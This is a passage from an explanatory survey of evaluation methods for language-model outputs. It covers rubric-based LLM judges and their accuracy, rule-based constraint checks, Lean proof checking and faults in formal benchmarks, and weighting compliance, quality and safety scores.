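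*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect of the same kind. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy (50% for guessing) was 82.2% when it graded one criterion at a time and wrote out its reasons, but 63.4% when it graded the whole list at once without reasons. The more accurate method calls the model once per criterion, so a ten-item rubric takes roughly ten times as many calls.

On the hard part of RubricEval, GPT-4o scored 56.0%, barely better than chance, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. The judges would err less often on ordinary responses, because the hard part contains only criteria on which four other judges had twice failed to agree. The labels are also imperfect. Two language models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, produced the labels for the hard part, which gives o3 an unfair advantage when it is tested as a judge. People agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 160 from the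 whole benchmark.

Pan and colleagues had three models grade the same responses by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the judges graded all the criteria at once, GPT-5.1 gave the responses 55% and GPT-4o gave them 80%. When they graded one criterion at a time and gave reasons, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. Two published rubric scores are therefore hard to compare unless the same judge produced both.

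Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges provided only about as much independent information as two. A judging method that does well on one test also may not do well on another. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models and 15 methods on four human-labelled datasets, and the results were not always consistent across them. An evaluator should therefore test the chosen judge on a sample of the responses it will grade.

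### What to leave to the rules

The strongest case for keeping rule-based checks comes from Harada and colleagues' ManyIFEval test. On prompts with five constraints, a GPT-4o judge passed 81.5% of responses, while a program passed 57.4%. If the constraints were independent, these pass rates would correspond to meeting 96.0% of individual constraints according to the judge and 89.5% according to the program. The judge would then have overlooked about six in ten violations, and its overestimate of 6.5 points per constraint would have grown to 24 points per prompt.

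That comparison treated the program's verdicts as correct. Wen, Ke and colleagues instead had people answer the same yes-or-no questions as the graders. On the 17% of questions that rules could decide, GPT-4 agreed with people 82.0% of the time, and adding rules raised agreement to 95.4%. On the open-ended questions, agreement was 86.3%.

Their method also handles a problem that IFEval's loose scoring solves only crudely. The language model first picks out the part of the response that the question applies to, such as the summary without its greeting, and a program then checks that part. The model can still select the wrong passage, but the program now does the counting.

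Newer judges probably count better than GPT-4o and GPT-4 did. But a model can at best match a program at checking whether a response obeys a ban on commas. The model also costs more to run, and its verdicts may change when the developer updates it.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, a proof checker can replace the judge altogether. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs as code, which either people or models can do. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. This avoids the disagreements over gaps and rigour that make proofs in ordinary language hard to grade. Researchers now use Lean to check major new results. One recent example is *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), which settles many cases of a conjecture in differential geometry.

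The kernel certifies only the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem, as with the incomplete specification in *SWE-Proof*. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The audit programs raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked certificate of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. These counts do not give a defect rate, since many warnings are harmless and the same problem can appear in several versions.

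Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero gives 0. A translator who overlooks these rules can change a problem without getting an error message. In one combinatorics problem, the translation assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a sequence, but under the definition used, 0 is always a period. The assumption could never hold, and anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could prove the translated statement without doing any combinatorics.

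Other faults are in the original problem. One benchmark states that the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The pair x = 1, y = 4 solves the equation and gives u = 2, so the left side is 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The correct formula swaps x and u, which gives 2 + √3 for this pair. Even a perfect prover would fail this problem and score lower as a result.

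Faults in the statements can raise or lower scores. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand, one prover solved three of them and another solved two. Neither had solved any of the originals. On another benchmark, repairing statements that were too weak lowered pass rates. Correcting only one kind of fault could make an overall score less accurate if the two had been cancelling out.

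Language models can help find bad translations, but they raise many false alarms. On a set of 92 problems chosen for the audit, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled faults. Only 24% of the faults it reported were real, so a person still has to review its reports.

The work on the LeBrun–Salamon conjecture used a more thorough check. AI agents wrote the Lean code, which relied on some results from earlier papers. The researchers then had GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to prove something stronger than they believed possible, or to find a counterexample to one of the earlier results. This turned up a formal statement that didn't match its source, and a published statement that the agents had translated correctly but that was false. The researchers later proved the earlier results in Lean one by one, so they no longer had to take them on trust. They also checked the main statements by hand,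 because a formal proof can't confirm that a definition means what mathematicians intend.

Automating the translation loses some of the certainty that the kernel provides. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that turns a model's answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Its precision was 84.5%, well below the roughly 99% of ordinary answer matching on mathematics. Lean is therefore most useful where experts have time to inspect the statement, or where many proofs share one carefully checked statement. It is of little use for judging whether an explanation of photosynthesis is clear, because nobody can write "clear" as a formal statement.

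### Three scores or one

An evaluator can assign each part of a response to the grader that handles it best. For the prompt "Explain how to disinfect a bathroom floor with bleach, in a numbered list of fewer than 80 words," a program checks the numbering and the word count. A model judge, given the whole prompt, grades four quality criteria one at a time: whether the response says how far to dilute the bleach, how long to leave it, and when to rinse, and whether these details are correct. A separate safety check assesses whether following the advice could injure someone.

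The table shows scores for three invented responses. Compliance is 1 if the response meets both constraints, quality is the share of the four criteria met, and safety is 1 if the advice is safe.

| Response | Compliance | Quality | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear steps in 70 words, ending with advice to add vinegar to the bleach | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Clear, safe steps in 95 words | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
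| "1. Clean the floor. 2. Dry it." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

All three have the same average score. The first could poison the reader, because mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas. The second is slightly too long, and the third is useless. Most people would readily choose the second, unless a program was going to cut the text off at 80 words.

For a whole model, the evaluator would report the average of each column and also the share of responses that do well on all three, because the averages don't show whether the same responses fail every check. If a model passes each of three checks 90% of the time, the share that passes all three can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Safety also needs its own prompts, with separate rates for helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so that a model can't earn a perfect score by refusing everything.

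The quality score should come with the judge's error rates, measured against people on a few hundred of the responses. For a pass-or-fail criterion, if the judge passes a share s of responses, the estimated true share is

(s − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

A lenient judge can shrink the measured difference between two models. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, models that answer 70% and 80% of questions correctly will score 72% and 78%, which reduces a 10-point difference to 6 points.

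Combining the scores also requires choosing weights. The three invented models below have the same simple average, but each comes first under one of the other weightings.

| Model | Compliance | Quality | Safety | Equal weights | Half on compliance (50/30/20) | Half on quality (20/50/30) | Half on safety (20/30/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 85 | 80 | **82.5** | 74.5 | 79.5 |
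| B | 75 | 85 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 81.5 | **80.5** |
| C | 80 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 81 | **82** | 78 |

A single number is sometimes unavoidable. Reinforcement learning needs one reward per response, so preference rewards and CALIF include quality in the constraint reward. A developer who can release only one version also has to weigh its faults somehow. A published evaluation doesn't need a single number. A company that feeds responses into other software may want model A, while one that runs a public advice service may rule out model C regardless of its quality score. These companies can apply their own weights to three separate scores, but they can't recover those scores from a combined score of 80.
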